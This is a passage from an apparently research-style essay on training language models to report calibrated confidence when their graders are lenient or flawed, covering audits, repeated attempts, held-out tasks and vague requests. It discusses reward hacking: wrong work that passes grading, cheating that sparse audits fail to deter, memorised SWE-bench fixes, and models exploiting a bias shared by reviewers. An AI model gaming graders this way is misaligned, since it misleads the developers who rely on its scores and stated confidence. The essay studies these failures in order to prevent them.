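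Cai and colleagues tested a partial version of this idea. They sent a random sample of rejected mathematics answers to a small language model, used its verdicts to estimate how often the main checker rejected correct work, and adjusted the training accordingly. A 7-billion-parameter model then got 43.1% of test problems right, compared with 41.1% when it trained on the main checker's verdicts alone. When the small language model was the only grader, the score was 29.6%, so a second grader isn't necessarily more useful than the first. They didn't audit the answers that passed, and overconfidence comes from wrong answers that pass.

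Audits can instead target the work that a grader rates highest. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose changes to how other models are built. A grader predicted how well each proposal would work without testing it, and the researchers periodically tested some of the top-rated proposals and updated the grader with the results. Without these updates, its rankings eventually became worse than random. Targeted audits are good at catching overrated work, but random audits are still necessary because the error rate among a grader's top-rated work is a poor guide to its overall error rate.

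Audits are less effective as a deterrent. If they cover 5% of attempts and only cancel the reward for wrong work that passed, cheating keeps 95% of its value. To deter cheating, the penalty would have to be more than 19 times the reward, and a single mistake by the auditor would then do a lot of damage. Such mistakes are likely. Two members of Zhang's team checked 15 fixes that the audit had labeled as wrong but passing, and one agreed with the label on 10 of them and the other on 12.

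A more promising use of audits is to train the model's answers on the weaker grader's verdicts, but train its stated confidence only on the sample audited by the stronger grader. The confidence would then match the stronger grader's standard, even if the weaker one is lenient. This is an inference, and it depends on having enough audited attempts.

### Repeated attempts as a measure of success

Repeated attempts at a task give a direct estimate of a model's chance of success on it, and they often require no extra computation because GRPO already needs several attempts per task. But the estimate is rough. If the true rate is 60%, an estimate from eight attempts will typically be off by about 17 points, and one from 50 attempts by about seven. More attempts don't correct a faulty grader, so in the first example even a thousand attempts would give an estimate of about 72%.

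A developer also can't avoid grading by checking whether the attempts agree. *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025) found that when a model failed a problem in all 16 attempts, the model tended to repeat the same wrong answer. A confidence estimate based on agreement would therefore tend to be high on problems the model always fails.

### Testing on unfamiliar tasks

Damani and colleagues' calibration training carried over only partly to unfamiliar questions, so a developer should keep whole kinds of task out of training and test on those. Zhang and colleagues did this for problem-solving by testing their models on tasks from software projects that weren't in the training set.

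The test tasks must also be new to the model. OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the description, for some SWE-bench Verified tasks. A model that has memorized the answers will have a high success rate, and may learn to be overconfident on new work.

The final check also needs a different grader from the one used in training. If the same lenient tests grade both, the model that states 92% will look well calibrated in both. The developer should also check whether the model states higher confidence when it is right than when it is wrong. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that on coding tasks, models' stated confidence clustered at the same few values for right and wrong answers, even after calibration training.

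### Are clean tasks worth the cost?

Tasks with reliable rewards are hard to produce and expensive to buy. The Beam report defines high-quality tasks as those with no errors in their rewards, and says that tasks from commercial vendors meet a high standard but cost a lot. Zhang and colleagues started with 2,265 tasks and ended with 1,087, and only 184 of 588 attempted repairs succeeded. Grading every attempt may not be feasible when measuring the true outcome requires a long experiment. Lin and colleagues calculate that carrying out all 25,600 proposals in a typical training run would have cost more than $16 million.

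The benefits are better established for solving tasks than for a model's judgment of its own work. Training on Zhang and colleagues' audited tasks raised their model's success rate by 2.4 and 2.7 percentage points on two sets of new tasks. Dropping the never-solved tasks instead brought no such gain. Tests that caught a quarter of the wrong fixes made no detectable difference to the success rate. They might still have improved calibration, which the study didn't measure.

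An easier option is to leave the training unchanged and use audit results to correct the model's stated confidence afterwards, as researchers do with ensemble weather forecasts. But this doesn't help the model tell good work from bad, and the correction may not hold for new kinds of task.

One objection is that clean tasks may not prepare a model for unclear ones. People often make requests without saying exactly what they want, and the mathematics behind calibration rewards doesn't cover such cases. Tan and colleagues, for example, assume that each question has a well-defined set of correct answers. When Zhang and colleagues repaired a task, they added the missing requirement to its description, which made the task clearer than the original request. A model trained only on clear tasks might never learn to be less confident when a request is vague.

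This objection applies to clear instructions more than to accurate grading. A developer can leave a request vague and still grade the result carefully, for example by asking five reviewers whether they would accept it. If three say yes, the target for the model's confidence is 60%. The squared-error score still works with these targets because the model scores best on average when it states the expected share of reviewers who will accept the work. The model could then learn that vague requests succeed less often, whereas a model trained with a grader that makes unpredictable mistakes learns only to predict the grader.

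The training set should therefore include vague tasks, in about the proportion the model will meet later. Vague tasks take more work to grade than clear ones because several people have to judge each result. Reviewers can also share a bias, such as a preference for confident writing, and a model that learned to exploit it would get more of its work accepted without improving it.
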